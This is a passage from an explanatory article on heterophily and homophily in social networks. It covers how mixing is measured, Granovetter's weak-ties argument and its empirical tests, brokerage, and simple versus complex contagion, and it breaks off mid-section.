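# Heterophily and bridging ties between social groups

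## What heterophily is and how it is measured

Heterophily is the forming of ties between people who differ in some attribute, such as race, class, religion or political opinion. Its opposite is homophily, the tendency of people to form ties with others who are like them. Both terms come from the study of social networks, which are sets of people and the ties between them. A tie can be almost any relation, such as a friendship, a marriage, asking a colleague for advice, or following an account on social media. Network researchers use "group" for any set of people who share the attribute, whether or not they know one another. A cross-group tie connects people in different groups.

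Homophily is much more common than heterophily. McPherson, Smith-Lovin and Cook (2001), in *Birds of a Feather*, reviewed most of a century of research and found homophily in marriage, friendship, work, advice and who appears in public with whom. Race and ethnicity divided American networks most deeply, followed by age, religion, education, occupation and gender, in roughly that order. Whatever spreads through social ties, such as news, habits or opinions, therefore tends to stay among similar people. Where homophily is strong, the network comes to consist of social monocultures, which are groups of closely tied people who share an attribute or view. How much spreads between these groups then depends on the few ties that connect them.

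### Where the two words come from

Paul Lazarsfeld and Robert Merton, sociologists at Columbia University, introduced the words "homophily" and "heterophily" in a 1954 essay on friendship in two American housing projects. *Homophily* (Kurgan, Brawley and colleagues, 2019), which draws on the archives, quotes their definition of heterophily as a tendency for friendships to form "between those who differ in some designated respect". Heterophily is therefore always relative to a specified attribute. Lazarsfeld and Merton divided these attributes into statuses, such as race, sex or education, and values, meaning opinions and beliefs.

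Lazarsfeld and Merton's evidence on values came from a project in Pittsburgh that housed black and white families in roughly equal numbers. Interviewers asked residents to name their three closest friends, and asked whether black and white people should live together in such projects and whether they got along in this one. Lazarsfeld and Merton used the answers to sort the white residents into liberals (34%), ambivalents (45%) and illiberals (21%). If friendships among these residents had formed at random, about 34% of the liberals' friends would have been liberals, but 45% were. Among the illiberals' friends, 24% were illiberals, compared with 21% expected by chance. The friendships therefore showed homophily, but more than half of the liberals' friendships and about three quarters of the illiberals' were with people who held a different view.

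This is thin support for an idea now close to an axiom. Albrecht, Chun and Kurgan (2021), in *Living In/difference, or How to Imagine Ambi-valent Networks*, point out that the illiberals' excess was not statistically significant, as Lazarsfeld and Merton admitted, and that the analysis left out the black residents. Of these residents, 88% gave liberal answers, which left too few of the other types to compare. They also point to a footnote in which Lazarsfeld and Merton call homophily and heterophily "descriptive, not interpretative, concepts". The terms describe a correlation between friends' attributes without explaining its cause.

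Both words then passed into research on diffusion, the spread of new ideas and practices through a society. *Diffusion of Innovations* (Rogers 2003), the standard textbook in that field, defines heterophily as the degree to which two people in contact differ. Some heterophily is necessary, since two people who know all the same things have nothing new to tell each other, but it also makes communication harder. Rogers opens with a two-year campaign in a Peruvian village of 200 families, where a health worker tried to persuade housewives to boil their drinking water. She visited 21 of the families between 15 and 25 times each and persuaded 11. She did better with women close to her own class and background, while the poorer housewives thought she was a snooper.

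### Preference, pattern and chance

People now use "heterophily" for at least three things. It can mean a preference, as when someone would rather befriend a person from another background than one from their own. It can mean a pattern, in which many of a network's ties cross group lines. In the strict sense, it means that there are more cross-group ties than chance would give. One can easily occur without another. For example, a lone foreigner in a village has only cross-group ties but may wish for some within their own group.

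A model by Li, Mobilia and colleagues (2021), in *How does homophily shape the topology of a dynamic network?*, lets one see how far a preference and the resulting pattern can diverge. The model has two equal groups of people with fixed, opposite opinions, and everyone wants a certain number of contacts. A person with too few contacts meets a random stranger and forms a tie with probability (1 + J)/2 if they agree and (1 − J)/2 if they do not. A person with too many contacts picks one at random and drops them with the probabilities the other way round. J is thus the strength of the preference, from 1 (only similar people will do) through 0 (indifference) to −1 (only different people will do). In the long run the fraction of ties that cross between the groups settles at

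1/2 − J/(1 + J²).

If J = 0.5, people accept three quarters of the similar strangers they meet and a quarter of the different ones. By the formula, a tenth of all ties then cross between groups, fewer than the quarter that the acceptance rates alone might suggest. The bias acts both when people make ties and when they drop them, so a three-to-one preference produces nine ties within groups for every one between them. If people prefer difference equally strongly (J = −0.5), nine ties in ten cross between groups.

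The chance baseline also needs care, because it depends on the pool people are assumed to choose from. McPherson and colleagues cite a national survey in which only 8% of American adults who named at least two confidants named one of another race. Random choice from the whole population would have produced more than seven times as much racial mixing. But people choose confidants from a narrower pool. In another survey in the same review, 34% of American workplaces were entirely white, so a white employee there who chose friends at random from among colleagues would have had only white friends. Such friendships can show strong homophily when compared with the national population and none when compared with the workplace.

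### Opportunity and choice

People may have similar friends because they prefer them or because they mostly meet similar people. McPherson and colleagues separate baseline homophily, which follows from group sizes alone, from inbreeding homophily, which is anything above that baseline. They warn against treating the excess as preference. Segregated schools, clubs and streets also produce it, and so does any correlation between the attribute under study and another that people care about.

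One way to separate preference from meeting opportunities is to model both. Currarini, Jackson and Pin (2009) did this in *Identifying Sources of Racial Homophily in High School Friendship Networks*, using friendships from a large survey of American schools. In their model, both the rates at which students meet and the value they place on friendships may favour their own race, and the estimates are the pair of biases that best reproduce the observed friendships. Preferences were fairly similar across races, with students valuing a friend of another race about 65 to 85 percent as much as one of the same race. Meeting bias differed much more. White students showed almost none, while the bias parameter for Asian and black students was almost six times as large. Currarini, Jackson and Pin state plainly that these results depend on the model. Any force the model omits will appear in the estimates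 as preference or meeting bias.

An experiment avoids that difficulty by controlling whom people have the opportunity to connect with. Mosleh, Martel and colleagues (2021), in *Shared partisanship dramatically increases social tie formation in a Twitter field experiment*, built eight Twitter accounts that looked like ordinary people and differed only in the party they supported and how strongly. They picked users who had shared posts from MSNBC or Fox News and worked out each user's leaning from the websites the user linked to. They then had one of the accounts, chosen at random, follow each user, and recorded who followed back. Ordinarily, a Democrat has more Democrats around, and Twitter's recommendations may add more. In the experiment, chance decided whether the account following a user supported the same party, so any difference in the response had to come from the user.

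Users were nearly three times as likely to follow back an account of their own party. The gap was about nine percentage points and did not differ significantly between Democrats and Republicans. Mosleh and colleagues had planned to approach 6,000 users over two weeks, but Twitter blocked their accounts after two days, and they stopped at 842. The users were also more political than most people, and following a stranger back takes only one click. The experiment shows that choice alone can produce political homophily, but not how much of the homophily on Twitter comes from choice, because the design held opportunity constant.

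It also left open whether users wanted agreeable posts or agreeable company. *Psychological Underpinnings of Partisan Bias in Tie Formation on Social Media* (Mosleh, Martel and Rand, 2024), a larger follow-up with 3,013 users, added politically neutral accounts and accounts that declared themselves to be bots. The gap in follow-back rates between own-party and other-party accounts was 4.7 percentage points for bots, which can offer posts but no company, and 17.9 points for accounts that looked human, so much of the effect is about people and not content. Compared with the neutral human-looking account, a shared party raised the follow-back rate by about 8 points and an opposing party lowered it by about 10. The difference between these two effects was well within the noise, so attraction to one's own side and avoidance of the other contributed about equally among these users. In a companion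 survey of 990 Twitter users, who were on average probably less engaged in politics, avoidance was the stronger of the two, though respondents only said what they would do about an imagined follower.

Choice and opportunity also reinforce each other over time. People often meet new friends through existing ones, and Kurgan and colleagues note that Facebook builds on this by suggesting friends of friends. If the existing friends are mostly alike, the suggestions will be too, so a segregated network stays segregated even if no one acts on a new preference for similar people.

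### Some hard cases

The same set of ties can be heterophilous in one attribute and homophilous in another. Networks of sexual contact are strongly heterophilous by gender, since most partnerships join a man and a woman. But American sexual partnerships are homophilous by race, as Karimi and Oliveira (2022) mention in passing in *On the inadequacy of nominal assortativity for assessing homophily in networks*. The pattern by gender also doesn't mean that people enjoy difference for its own sake.

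A claim that a network is "diverse" is incomplete unless it specifies the attribute. If a surgeon and a bus driver who vote alike are friends, their friendship crosses a class line but not a political one. It may well bring news of a job opening, or of how a hospital treats its porters, to people who would not otherwise have heard it, but it is unlikely to bring them an unfamiliar political argument. Attributes tend to be correlated, so ties that cross one social line often cross several. The sociologist Peter Blau called this consolidation, and McPherson and colleagues use it to explain why there are fewer marriages between black and white Americans than the sizes of the two populations would predict.

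Small minorities, whose members can hardly avoid outsiders, cause most of the difficulty in measuring heterophily. McPherson and colleagues report that the smallest ethnic groups in the United States have networks made up mostly of majority contacts. These groups are heterophilous in pattern but may not be in the strict sense. If a group makes up 2% of a city and has 20% of its friendships inside the group, its members are choosing, or meeting, each other at ten times the rate expected by chance.

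### The two-group model and its measures

Much of the theory about cross-group ties is easier to compare when it is described using one simple network. The network has two groups of equal size, A and B, and everyone has the same number of ties. A fraction μ of all ties, called the mixing share, crosses between A and B, and the ties are otherwise random. At μ = 0 the groups are separate. At μ = 0.5 mixing is random, meaning that group membership makes no difference to who is tied to whom. Above 0.5 there is heterophily in the strict sense, and at μ = 1 every tie crosses. If everyone has 20 ties and μ = 0.1, a typical person has 18 contacts in their own group and two in the other.

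Raising μ in this model replaces contacts inside the group with contacts outside it, which is different from adding ties between groups while keeping all the old ones. Because μ is only a total, a mixing share of 0.1 could mean that everyone has two contacts in the other group, or that a fifth of each group has ten and the rest have none. In the second case, everything that passes between A and B has to go through that fifth.

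The simplest measure of homophily is the share of same-group ties. For a group whose members have on average s ties to their own kind and d to others, it is

H = s / (s + d).

In the two-group model H is just 1 − μ. The E-I index (external minus internal) carries the same information on a different scale. With E the number of ties that leave the group and I the number that stay inside,

E-I = (E − I) / (E + I).

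It runs from −1, when all ties are internal, to +1, when all are external, and in the two-group model it equals 2μ − 1. Neither measure adjusts for group size.

The sociologist James Coleman's index, from 1958, does. Let w be the group's share of the population, which is also the share of same-group ties its members would have if they formed ties at random. Coleman's index is

(H − w) / (1 − w),

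or the excess over chance divided by the largest excess possible. Currarini and colleagues show why the division is needed by comparing two groups that each have 96% of their friendships inside the group, one of them making up 95% of the population and the other 5%. The index is 0.2 for the large group, which is barely above chance, and about 0.96 for the small one. Negative values mean fewer same-group ties than chance, and Currarini and colleagues call this inbreeding heterophily.

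Mark Newman's assortativity coefficient applies the same idea to the whole network at once. Write eᵢⱼ for the fraction of ties that run from group i to group j, counting each tie once in each direction, and aᵢ for the fraction of all tie ends that belong to group i. Then

r = (Σ eᵢᵢ − Σ aᵢ²) / (1 − Σ aᵢ²).

The first sum is the share of ties that stay within groups, and the second is the share expected if tie ends were joined at random. The coefficient is 1 when no ties cross between groups and 0 when the two sums are equal.

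Coleman's and Newman's corrected measures are identical for two equal groups. In Coleman's index, H = 1 − μ and w = 1/2, so the index is (1/2 − μ)/(1/2) = 1 − 2μ. In Newman's, the within-group share is also 1 − μ. Each group has half of the tie ends, so the chance term is 1/4 + 1/4 = 1/2, and the result is again 1 − 2μ. The E-I index is the same number with its sign reversed, 2μ − 1. The choice of measure therefore hardly matters in this case, since all three can be calculated from μ alone.

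### A minority of ten in a hundred

This agreement does not hold when the groups are unequal in size. A network of 100 people with ten ties each has 500 ties. If ten of the people form a minority and half of their ties go outside it, 50 of the minority's 100 tie ends lead to the majority. Those same 50 ties account for only 50 of the majority's 900 tie ends.

| Measure | Minority | Majority | Whole network | Whole network at chance |
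|---|---|---|---|---|
| Share of same-group ties | 0.50 | 0.94 | 0.90 | 0.82 |
| E-I index | 0 | −0.89 | −0.80 | −0.64 |
| Coleman's index | 0.44 | 0.44 | n/a | 0 |
| Assortativity | n/a | n/a | 0.44 | 0 |

Nine in ten ties in this network stay within a group, but chance alone would give a share of 0.1² + 0.9² = 0.82, because most people belong to the majority and most pairs are therefore majority pairs. The share of same-group ties, taken alone, thus makes the network look more segregated than it is. The E-I index for each group makes the minority look open and the majority closed, but both values count the same 50 cross-group ties, which are half of the minority's ties and one eighteenth of the majority's. Those fractions could not be equal while the groups differ so much in size, however willing both groups were to form ties with each other.

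Coleman's index removes the effect of group size and is 0.44 for both groups. The two values always match when there are two groups with the same number of ties per person, and they also equal Newman's coefficient. All three are 1 minus the ratio of actual cross-group ties to those expected by chance, here 1 − 0.10/0.18. There are a little over half as many cross-group ties as random mixing would produce. The minority, which looked perfectly balanced on the E-I index, has five times as many ties to its own members as chance would give.

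The measures disagree because they measure different things. The raw share, here 0.50, is the right measure of how much a minority member hears from the majority, while the corrected measures are better for judging whether people lean towards their own kind. The corrected measures have weaknesses too. Coleman's index, for example, can make strong heterophily in a small group look negligible. If the ten minority members had no ties to each other, their index would be (0 − 0.1)/0.9, or about −0.11, even though no group can be more heterophilous than that. To measure how outgoing a group is, Currarini and colleagues suggest a heterophily index that divides the same difference, H − w, by −w instead of 1 − w. In this case it gives (0 − 0.1)/(−0.1), or 1, the maximum.

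Karimi and Oliveira raise a different objection, that assortativity misstates the underlying preference when one group is small. In their model, people accept a same-group tie with probability h and a cross-group tie with probability 1 − h. When h is 0.8 and the groups are equal in size, the assortativity coefficient r is 0.6. If the minority shrinks to a tenth of the population and h stays the same, their formula gives about 0.28, and r approaches zero as the minority shrinks further. They correct for this by dividing each entry of the table of ties by the sizes of the two groups involved before computing r. On GitHub, a site where programmers share code, women made up 6% of the network they studied, and the correction raises the coefficient for gender from 0.04 to about 0.15. Among computer scientists who publish together, the ordinary coefficient for gender roughly doubled between 1980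 and 2010, while the adjusted coefficient stayed near 0.15. The minority's share nearly doubled over the same period, from 11% to 21%, which suggests that the rise in the ordinary coefficient reflected group size rather than growing segregation.

A single number cannot describe groups that behave differently from each other. If the minority accepts its own members with probability 0.8 and the majority accepts its own with probability 0.2, Karimi and Oliveira's formula gives an assortativity of zero, the same as for a population with no preference. For such cases, they recommend estimating each group's tendency separately.

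Finally, opinions can vary along a continuous scale instead of falling into two groups. In *Quantifying opinion homophily in online social networks*, Luan, Ancona and colleagues (2026) placed Reddit and Twitter users on such a scale and measured how widely the opinions of each user's contacts were spread along it. As a baseline for chance, they used reshuffled versions of the same network, in which everyone kept the same number of ties but had their partners reassigned. Contacts' opinions were more closely clustered in the real networks than in the reshuffled ones in all three datasets, moderately so among people who replied to each other and more strongly among people who followed each other. The positions on the scale are rough because they were inferred from the tone of people's posts or the links they shared. The comparison with a reshuffled network is still sound in principle, and it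 doesn't require dividing people into groups.

For studying how news or behaviour spreads, the raw share of ties within and between groups is usually more useful than a measure adjusted for chance, because spread depends on the ties that actually exist. If 90 per cent of ties are within groups, there are few routes between them, whether the cause is prejudice, housing policy or the groups' relative sizes.

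### A separate use in machine learning

A search for "heterophily" turns up many machine-learning papers that have little to do with society. In these papers, the word describes a graph (a set of nodes joined by links) in which linked nodes tend to belong to different classes, as when fraudulent accounts link mostly to honest ones. A graph neural network, a common tool for guessing a node's class, blends each node's data with that of its neighbours. If the neighbours belong to other classes, this can blur the differences the network needs to tell the classes apart. Researchers long considered heterophily harmful for this reason, but later work found that only some forms of it are. If every neighbour belongs to the opposite class, the neighbours are an excellent clue to the node's own class. The hardest graphs are often those with a middling mixture of same-class and different-class links.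 This literature mostly uses "heterophily" to describe the pattern of links, not anyone's preferences.

### Terms for what spreads

A seed is a person or account that holds or posts the content at the start of its spread. In simple contagion, a single exposure can be enough to pass the content on, as with easily believed news. In complex contagion, people adopt something only after several of their contacts have done so, as may happen with a risky or demanding change of behaviour. The number or share of contacts a person needs is that person's threshold. A bridge is a tie, or a set of ties, that provides the only short route between two parts of a network. A weak tie is one between people who have little contact, are not close or share few friends. It may link members of the same group, and a bridge may be a strong tie. Opinion polarisation is a division of opinions into distant camps. Affective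 polarisation is dislike of the other camp, and it can grow even when opinions do not change.

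## Bridges, weak ties and brokers

The mixing share μ counts the ties between two groups, but some ties carry much more news than others. In the best-known account of which ties matter, *The Strength of Weak Ties* (1973), the American sociologist Mark Granovetter argued that people tend to hear new things from acquaintances more than from close friends, because acquaintances move in different circles. His argument concerns how close two people are rather than whether they are alike, though the two are related because close friends tend to be similar.

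### Granovetter's argument

Granovetter defined the strength of a tie as a combination of the time two people spend on it, its emotional intensity, how much they confide in each other and the favours they exchange. He started from the premise that two close friends of the same person tend to know each other. Suppose Ann is close to Ben and Carol. If she spends 60% of her time with Ben and, independently, 40% with Carol, all three will be together 24% of the time, so Ben and Carol will probably meet. They are also likely to get on, since both resemble Ann and each would feel some strain at disliking a good friend's friend.

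To work out the consequences of this tendency, Granovetter exaggerated it into a rule that Ben and Carol always have at least a weak tie. He called the arrangement in which they have no tie the "forbidden triad". This arrangement seems to be uncommon. The sociologist James Davis had examined 651 charts of who chose whom, and in 90% of them it was rarer than expected by chance. But the premise depends on the friends being able to meet. If Ann's closest friends are a colleague in Leeds and a cousin in Toronto, they may never be in the same room. The point about similarity also weakens if Ann resembles the colleague in profession and the cousin in religion, since the two may have little in common.

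If the rule holds, a strong tie is hardly ever a bridge. When Ann is close to both Ben and Carol, Ben and Carol also have a tie, so news can pass from Ann to Ben through Carol as well as directly. A strong tie can be a bridge only if neither person has another close friend. Apart from that case, all bridges are weak ties, although a weak tie need not be a bridge. In a large network, two people who share a tie are usually also connected by a longer route, so Granovetter extended the argument to local bridges, which are ties between people who have no contact in common. Without the tie, these people would be at least three steps apart.

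Granovetter (1983), in a review also called *The Strength of Weak Ties*, describes a test of this step. Noah Friedkin surveyed biologists at an American university and received 97 replies. He counted a tie as strong if both people reported discussing current work with each other, and as weak if only one did. All 11 local bridges in the network were weak ties. Since 69% of all ties were weak, the probability that 11 ties picked at random would all be weak is 0.69¹¹, or about 0.017.

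The conclusion about news also depends on people on the far side of a bridge knowing different things and passing them on. Friedkin accepted that information that crosses a local bridge is usually new, but he doubted that much crosses regularly, because a regular flow may need several short routes. Granovetter had made a similar concession in a footnote to the 1973 paper, where he said that strong ties will carry much more information than weak ones if it flows in proportion to the time people spend together.

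Granovetter's own evidence came from professionals, technicians and managers in a Boston suburb who had recently changed jobs. Of 54 people who had heard of their job through a contact, 16.7% said they were seeing that person at least twice a week at the time, 27.8% said once a year or less, and 55.6% fell in between. The middle category covers everything from a few meetings a year to weekly contact, so the case for weak ties rests largely on comparing the 15 people who rarely saw their contact with the nine who saw theirs often. The figures also have no baseline for how many friends and acquaintances people have. Most people probably have more acquaintances than close friends, so acquaintances might supply most job news even if each one were less useful than a friend. Granovetter acknowledged this objection, but replied that one might still expect close friends' greater motivation to help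 to make up for their smaller number.

An experiment by the psychologist Stanley Milgram and his colleagues gives more direct evidence on ties between groups. They asked people to send a booklet towards a stranger by passing it to someone they knew, who would do the same. In one version the first senders were white and the stranger was black, so at some point a white sender had to pass the booklet to a black recipient. Granovetter calculated that 50% of the chains reached the stranger when the white sender described this recipient as an acquaintance, and 26% when the sender said "friend". But the senders chose their own recipients, so those who chose a friend may have differed in other ways.

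By 1983 Granovetter had narrowed the claim, arguing that only weak ties that are also bridges should be especially valuable. He thought poorer people's weak ties often led only to acquaintances of their friends and relatives. In a survey of 1,780 adults in the Philadelphia area, finding a job through a weak tie was associated with lower income among the least educated and higher income among the well educated. In a survey of men in upstate New York, weak ties were associated with better jobs only when they led to someone in a high-status occupation. Part of the benefit may therefore come from whom a tie reaches rather than its weakness.

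### Five terms that overlap

Much confusion in this field comes from treating a weak tie, a bridge and a cross-group tie as the same thing. The table adds two related terms, the long tie and the structural hole, and gives an example of each term that does not fit at least one of the others.

| Term | Definition | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Weak tie | Little contact, closeness or overlap of friends | A colleague you seldom talk to who knows all your friends at work (weak, but not a bridge) |
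| Long tie | A tie between people who would be many steps apart without it | Childhood friends in different countries who phone every week and share no other friends (long, but not weak) |
| Bridge | The only short route between two parts of a network | Two nurses who provide the only link between the staffs of two hospitals (a bridge, but not a cross-group tie if the attribute is occupation) |
| Cross-group tie | A tie whose ends lie in different groups | Neighbours who vote for different parties and know everyone in the same street (cross-group, but not a bridge) |
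| Structural hole | A missing tie between two sets of people | A manager's contacts in sales and engineering, who have never met (a gap, not a tie) |

In the two-group model, cross-group ties can be common while bridges are rare. If everyone has 18 contacts in their own group and two in the other, a person who lost both cross-group contacts could still reach the other group in two steps through almost any friend. Ties within each group are also random, so if the groups are large, two contacts of the same person seldom know each other. Granovetter's argument depends on tight circles of friends within the groups, which the basic model lacks.

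### What telephone records show

Telephone companies' records made it possible to check the argument on whole populations. Onnela, Saramäki and colleagues (2007), in *Structure and tie strengths in mobile communication networks*, used 18 weeks of calls among 4.6 million people in one country. They counted a tie wherever two people had each called the other, which gave 7.0 million ties, and measured its strength by total talking time. For each tie they also calculated how far the two people's contacts overlap:

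O = n / [(k₁ − 1) + (k₂ − 1) − n],

where n is the number of contacts they share and k₁ and k₂ are the numbers of contacts each has. O is 0 if they share none and 1 if they share all. Overlap rose with talking time for about 95% of ties, as Granovetter's premise about close friends implies.

Onnela and colleagues then deleted ties from the network, starting with the weakest, and it fell apart suddenly once about 80% of the ties were gone. When they started with the strongest, it only shrank gradually. Weak ties thus hold the network together, but this does not mean they spread news well. In a simulation, news started with a random person and passed along each tie with a probability proportional to its talking time. It spread quickly inside a community, stalled, and only later reached another. Most people first heard it over a tie of intermediate strength, because the weakest ties carried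 too little talk and the strongest mostly joined people in the same circle. The study did not observe real news, and the result depends on the assumed link between talking time and the chance of passing news on.

Other data suggest that ties between distant parts of a network can be strong. Park, Blumenstock and Macy (2018), in *Network Wormholes*, examined 11 networks on four continents, with 56 million Twitter users and 58 million mobile phone subscribers. Ties spanning long distances in the network were nearly as strong as ties within a small circle of friends. Lyu, Yuan and colleagues (2021), in *Investigating and Modeling the Dynamics of Long Ties*, found the same pattern in two years of calls and texts. They measured a tie's range, the number of steps between the two people by the shortest route other than the tie itself. A range of 2 means the two people share a contact. Ties with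 a range of 6 or more were about as strong as ties with a range of 2, and those in between were weaker.

These results can be consistent with those of Onnela and colleagues if very long ties are rare, because a few strong ones would then hardly affect the average strength of all ties without shared contacts. But they conflict with Granovetter's strict rule, because two people who are close, have other close friends and share no contacts form the triad he assumed never occurs. Some of the conflict may come from the data. Call records miss ties between people who meet only in person, so two people with many friends in common could appear to have none.

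Lyu and colleagues also followed ties over time and found that new long ties began with less contact than new short ones but were the most likely to survive. The pattern also appeared among people with similar numbers of contacts, so it was not just due to people with few contacts, who have more long ties. Lyu and colleagues suggest that long ties last because they are valuable enough for people to put effort into them. However, of the ties with a range of 6 or more that survived into the next three months, 36% were no longer long because the two people had gained a shared contact.

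MIT IDE's *New Research Dives Into the Importance of Long Ties* (2023) describes a study by Eaman Jahani, Dean Eckles and two colleagues, who found that long ties, which connect people without mutual contacts, are associated with individuals' success within firms and with the prosperity of places. Eckles told MIT Sloan that the long ties people use often are the most advantageous. But the link is a correlation, and success may itself bring people distant contacts.

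Frequency of contact is also an imperfect measure of tie strength, because it captures only one part of Granovetter's definition. The Copenhagen research group NERDS classified messages between American Reddit users by whether they conveyed knowledge or support. The diversity of those ties accounted for 62% of the variation in GDP per person between states, compared with 30% for a measure based on how often people interacted.

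### The LinkedIn experiments

Surveys and call records cannot show whether a weak tie causes anyone to get a job, because ambitious or sociable people may collect acquaintances and also change jobs often. In 2022 a team from LinkedIn, Harvard, Stanford and MIT published an experimental test. Between 2015 and 2019, LinkedIn, the professional networking site, randomly assigned users to different versions of its People You May Know feature, which suggests new connections. Some versions led users to form more weak ties and others more strong ones. The experiments covered more than 20 million people, who formed about 2 billion new ties and took 600,000 new jobs during that period.

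The team measured a tie's strength by the number of mutual connections and by how often the two people messaged each other. It counted a job as passing along a tie if one person joined a company where the other had worked for at least a year, and the two had been connected for at least a year before the move. In a simple correlation, strong ties carried more jobs. But when the team used only the differences in ties produced by the random assignment, moderately weak ties, with about ten mutual connections, were the most likely to lead to a job, and ties with fewer or more were less likely to. When strength was measured by messaging, the weakest ties helped most and the strongest least.

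These curves come from the 2015 experiments, which involved over 4 million people, almost all in the United States. The 2019 experiments were much larger but too recent for the team to track later job moves, so it used them to study job applications. Adding weak ties led people to apply for more jobs overall. The advantage of weak ties was clearest in industries that depend heavily on software and information technology. In industries with less software and fewer robots, strong ties produced more applications.

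The experiments are good evidence that moderately weak ties help people change jobs. They are weaker evidence that these ties help by passing on information, because nobody recorded what passed between the two people. The contact may have mentioned a vacancy, recommended the applicant, or made the company seem familiar. Granovetter's survey has the same problem. In 39.1% of the cases he traced, the news came directly from an employer the job changer already knew, and in another 45.3% there was only one person in between. When chains are this short, a contact can recommend the applicant as well as pass on news.

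The peak at ten mutual connections also fits badly with the part of the argument about bridges. Two people with ten contacts in common have ten two-step routes between them, so their tie is not even a local bridge. But LinkedIn users often have hundreds of connections, many of them slight, so the tie may still join people who move in fairly different circles. The team also did not test whether ties between people of different races, classes or opinions did better than others.

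### Brokers, variety and volume

The sociologist Ronald Burt studied the same problem from the position of the person in the middle. A broker has contacts on both sides of a structural hole. Brokers can learn what each side knows and may also control what passes between the two. In the two-group model, if a fifth of each group holds all the cross-group ties, those people are the brokers.

Burt measured how far a person lacks such opportunities with an index called constraint. Let pᵢⱼ be the share of person i's contact time that goes to j. Constraint is then

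cᵢ = Σⱼ (pᵢⱼ + Σ_q pᵢ_q p_qⱼ)²,

where q stands for i's other contacts. The inner sum is the time that leads to j indirectly. A person who divides their time equally between two contacts who do not know each other has a constraint of 2 × 0.5² = 0.5. If the two contacts do know each other, and also divide their time equally, it rises to 2 × (0.5 + 0.25)² = 1.125.

Low constraint should bring more varied news, but it may also bring less news in total. Aral and Van Alstyne (2011), in *The Diversity-Bandwidth Trade-off*, illustrate this with two people, Alex and Beth. Alex has two contacts who do not know each other. Each knows about four topics that the other does not and tells him about two, so he hears four new things. Beth has two close contacts who both know about the same four topics, and each tells her about three. She learns three things from the first contact. Each item from the second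 has a one in four chance of being the topic she has not yet heard, so she can expect 3 × 1/4 = 0.75 more, or 3.75 in all. Alex does slightly better, as Granovetter would predict, but small changes to these numbers reverse the result.

| Change from the starting case | New items for Alex | New items for Beth |
|---|---|---|
| None | 4 | 3.75 |
| Alex's contacts each tell him one item, and Beth's tell her four | 2 | 4 |
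| Half of what Alex's contacts know overlaps | 3 | 3.75 |
| Every contact knows 12 topics instead of four | 4 | 5.25 |
| What contacts know changes between Beth's two conversations | 4 | 6 |

Varied contacts are therefore more useful when they know quite different things, when there are few topics to cover and when the facts change slowly. Frequent contact with a close circle is more useful under the opposite conditions. Aral and Van Alstyne contrast roof repair, where a roofer can rely on occasional tips about jobs, with stock trading, where a tip may be worthless by the time an acquaintance passes it on.

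They tested the idea on ten months of email at an American executive recruiting firm, where 87% of eligible employees took part. When a recruiter's network became more diverse by one standard deviation (a measure of how spread out values are), the volume of email per contact fell by about 21%. Network diversity was associated with an increase of 0.15 standard deviations in the variety of incoming information, compared with 0.085 for volume per contact. But volume per contact raised the total amount of new information by 0.35 standard deviations, compared with only 0.07 for network diversity.

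Overlap between contacts reduced the value of a diverse network, while fast-changing news and a wider range of topics increased the value of a high volume of communication. These effects appeared for the total amount of new information but not for its variety. The study covers one firm whose employees shared an occupation, and their networks were not randomly assigned. The results suggest that a cross-group tie can bring unfamiliar news but add little to the total if the two people rarely talk.

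### When similar contacts are more useful

People who differ may also understand each other less well when they talk, as in Rogers's example of the health worker in Peru. In his 1983 review, Granovetter adds an explanation from the sociologist Rose Coser, who drew on Basil Bernstein's work on language. People from different backgrounds have to spell out much that people who know each other well can leave unsaid. A job vacancy is easy to describe to an acquaintance, but teaching someone to use complicated software may take long explanations and a willingness to help. Persuasion may also depend on closeness. In an Israeli kibbutz, Gabriel Weimann found that weak ties carried news between circles but that most influence passed through strong ties. This matters for behaviour that people adopt only after several of their contacts have done so.

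People can also learn more about their own prospects from the experience of others like them. Aybas and Jackson (2026) model this in *Social Learning with Endogenous Information and the Countervailing Effects of Homophily*. People in two groups, blue and green, choose between a safe option, such as a minimum-wage job, and a risky one, such as going to university. The risky option pays off either for everyone or for no one, but taking it has a high cost for some people and none for others. Before choosing, each person sees what a few friends from the previous generation did, what it cost them and whether they came out ahead.

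People learn nothing from the result of a friend who had nothing to lose by taking the risk. They can learn from a friend who had a lot to lose and took it anyway. Similar friends are therefore more informative, provided that some of them have taken the risk. If nobody in a group has, everyone may keep to the safe option for lack of evidence, even if the risky one would have been better.

Aybas and Jackson work out the balance for a case in which high-cost greens avoid the risk unless they see someone like them succeed, while blues take it unless they see someone fail. Let h be the share of a green person's friends who are green, d the number of friends, and π_g and π_b the shares of greens and blues who face a high cost. If the risky option does pay off, the share of high-cost greens who take it in generation t is

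gₜ = 1 − (1 − [h π_g gₜ₋₁ + (1 − h) π_b])ᵈ.

The square bracket is the chance that any one friend provides useful evidence. A green friend does so if that friend faced a high cost and took the risk, which has probability π_g gₜ₋₁. A blue friend does so with probability π_b, since all the high-cost blues take the risk. The outer part of the formula turns this into the chance that at least one of d friends does. More green friends help in the long run only if π_g g is greater than π_b, which requires both that π_g exceeds π_b and that d is greater than

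log[(π_g − π_b)/π_g] / log(1 − π_b).

With π_g = 0.6 and π_b = 0.3, the values Aybas and Jackson use in an illustration, the threshold is 1.94, so homophily helps anyone with two or more friends. In the equation's solution, raising h from 0.5 to 0.9 cuts the long-run share of high-cost greens who take the risk from 21% to about 7% among those with one friend, but raises it only from 94% to 98% among those with five. The threshold also depends heavily on how the groups differ. If π_g is 0.35 instead of 0.6, homophily helps only those with at least six friends, and if π_g is no higher than π_b, it never helps.

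Aybas and Jackson's model has not been fitted to data, and a different assumption about where information comes from can reverse its conclusion. They cite earlier work by Ilan Lobel and Evan Sadler, in which homophily is more useful when people have few contacts than when they have many. The amount of information in Lobel and Sadler's model does not depend on what people choose, whereas in Aybas and Jackson's, information about the risky option exists only if someone has tried it, so a group with few outside contacts can fail to produce any.

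The value of a cross-group tie can change over time. Aybas and Jackson give the example of mentoring for a group that has rarely entered some profession. At first, its members gain most from mentors in the group that already enters it, because hardly anyone in their own group has evidence to offer. Once enough of their own members have entered, mentors from the same group become more useful, because their costs are closer to those of the people they mentor.

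## Content that needs one contact and content that needs several

Granovetter argued in 1973 that weak ties help spread "whatever is to be diffused", but much of his evidence was about job news. People can pass on news of a vacancy after hearing it once, but they may want to see several friends join a strike before joining. The same tie between two groups can therefore spread some content well but fail to spread other content.

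### Two rules of adoption

Models of simple contagion give every adopting contact the same independent chance, β, of passing the content on. A person with x adopting contacts then adopts with probability

1 − (1 − β)ˣ,

since (1 − β)ˣ is the chance that all x contacts fail to pass it on. "Adopting" can mean believing a piece of news, reposting it or taking up a behaviour. Models of complex contagion use a threshold, θ, instead. A person with fewer than θ adopting contacts never adopts, and a person with θ or more always does. The last column of the table shows a compromise in which one contact is occasionally enough.

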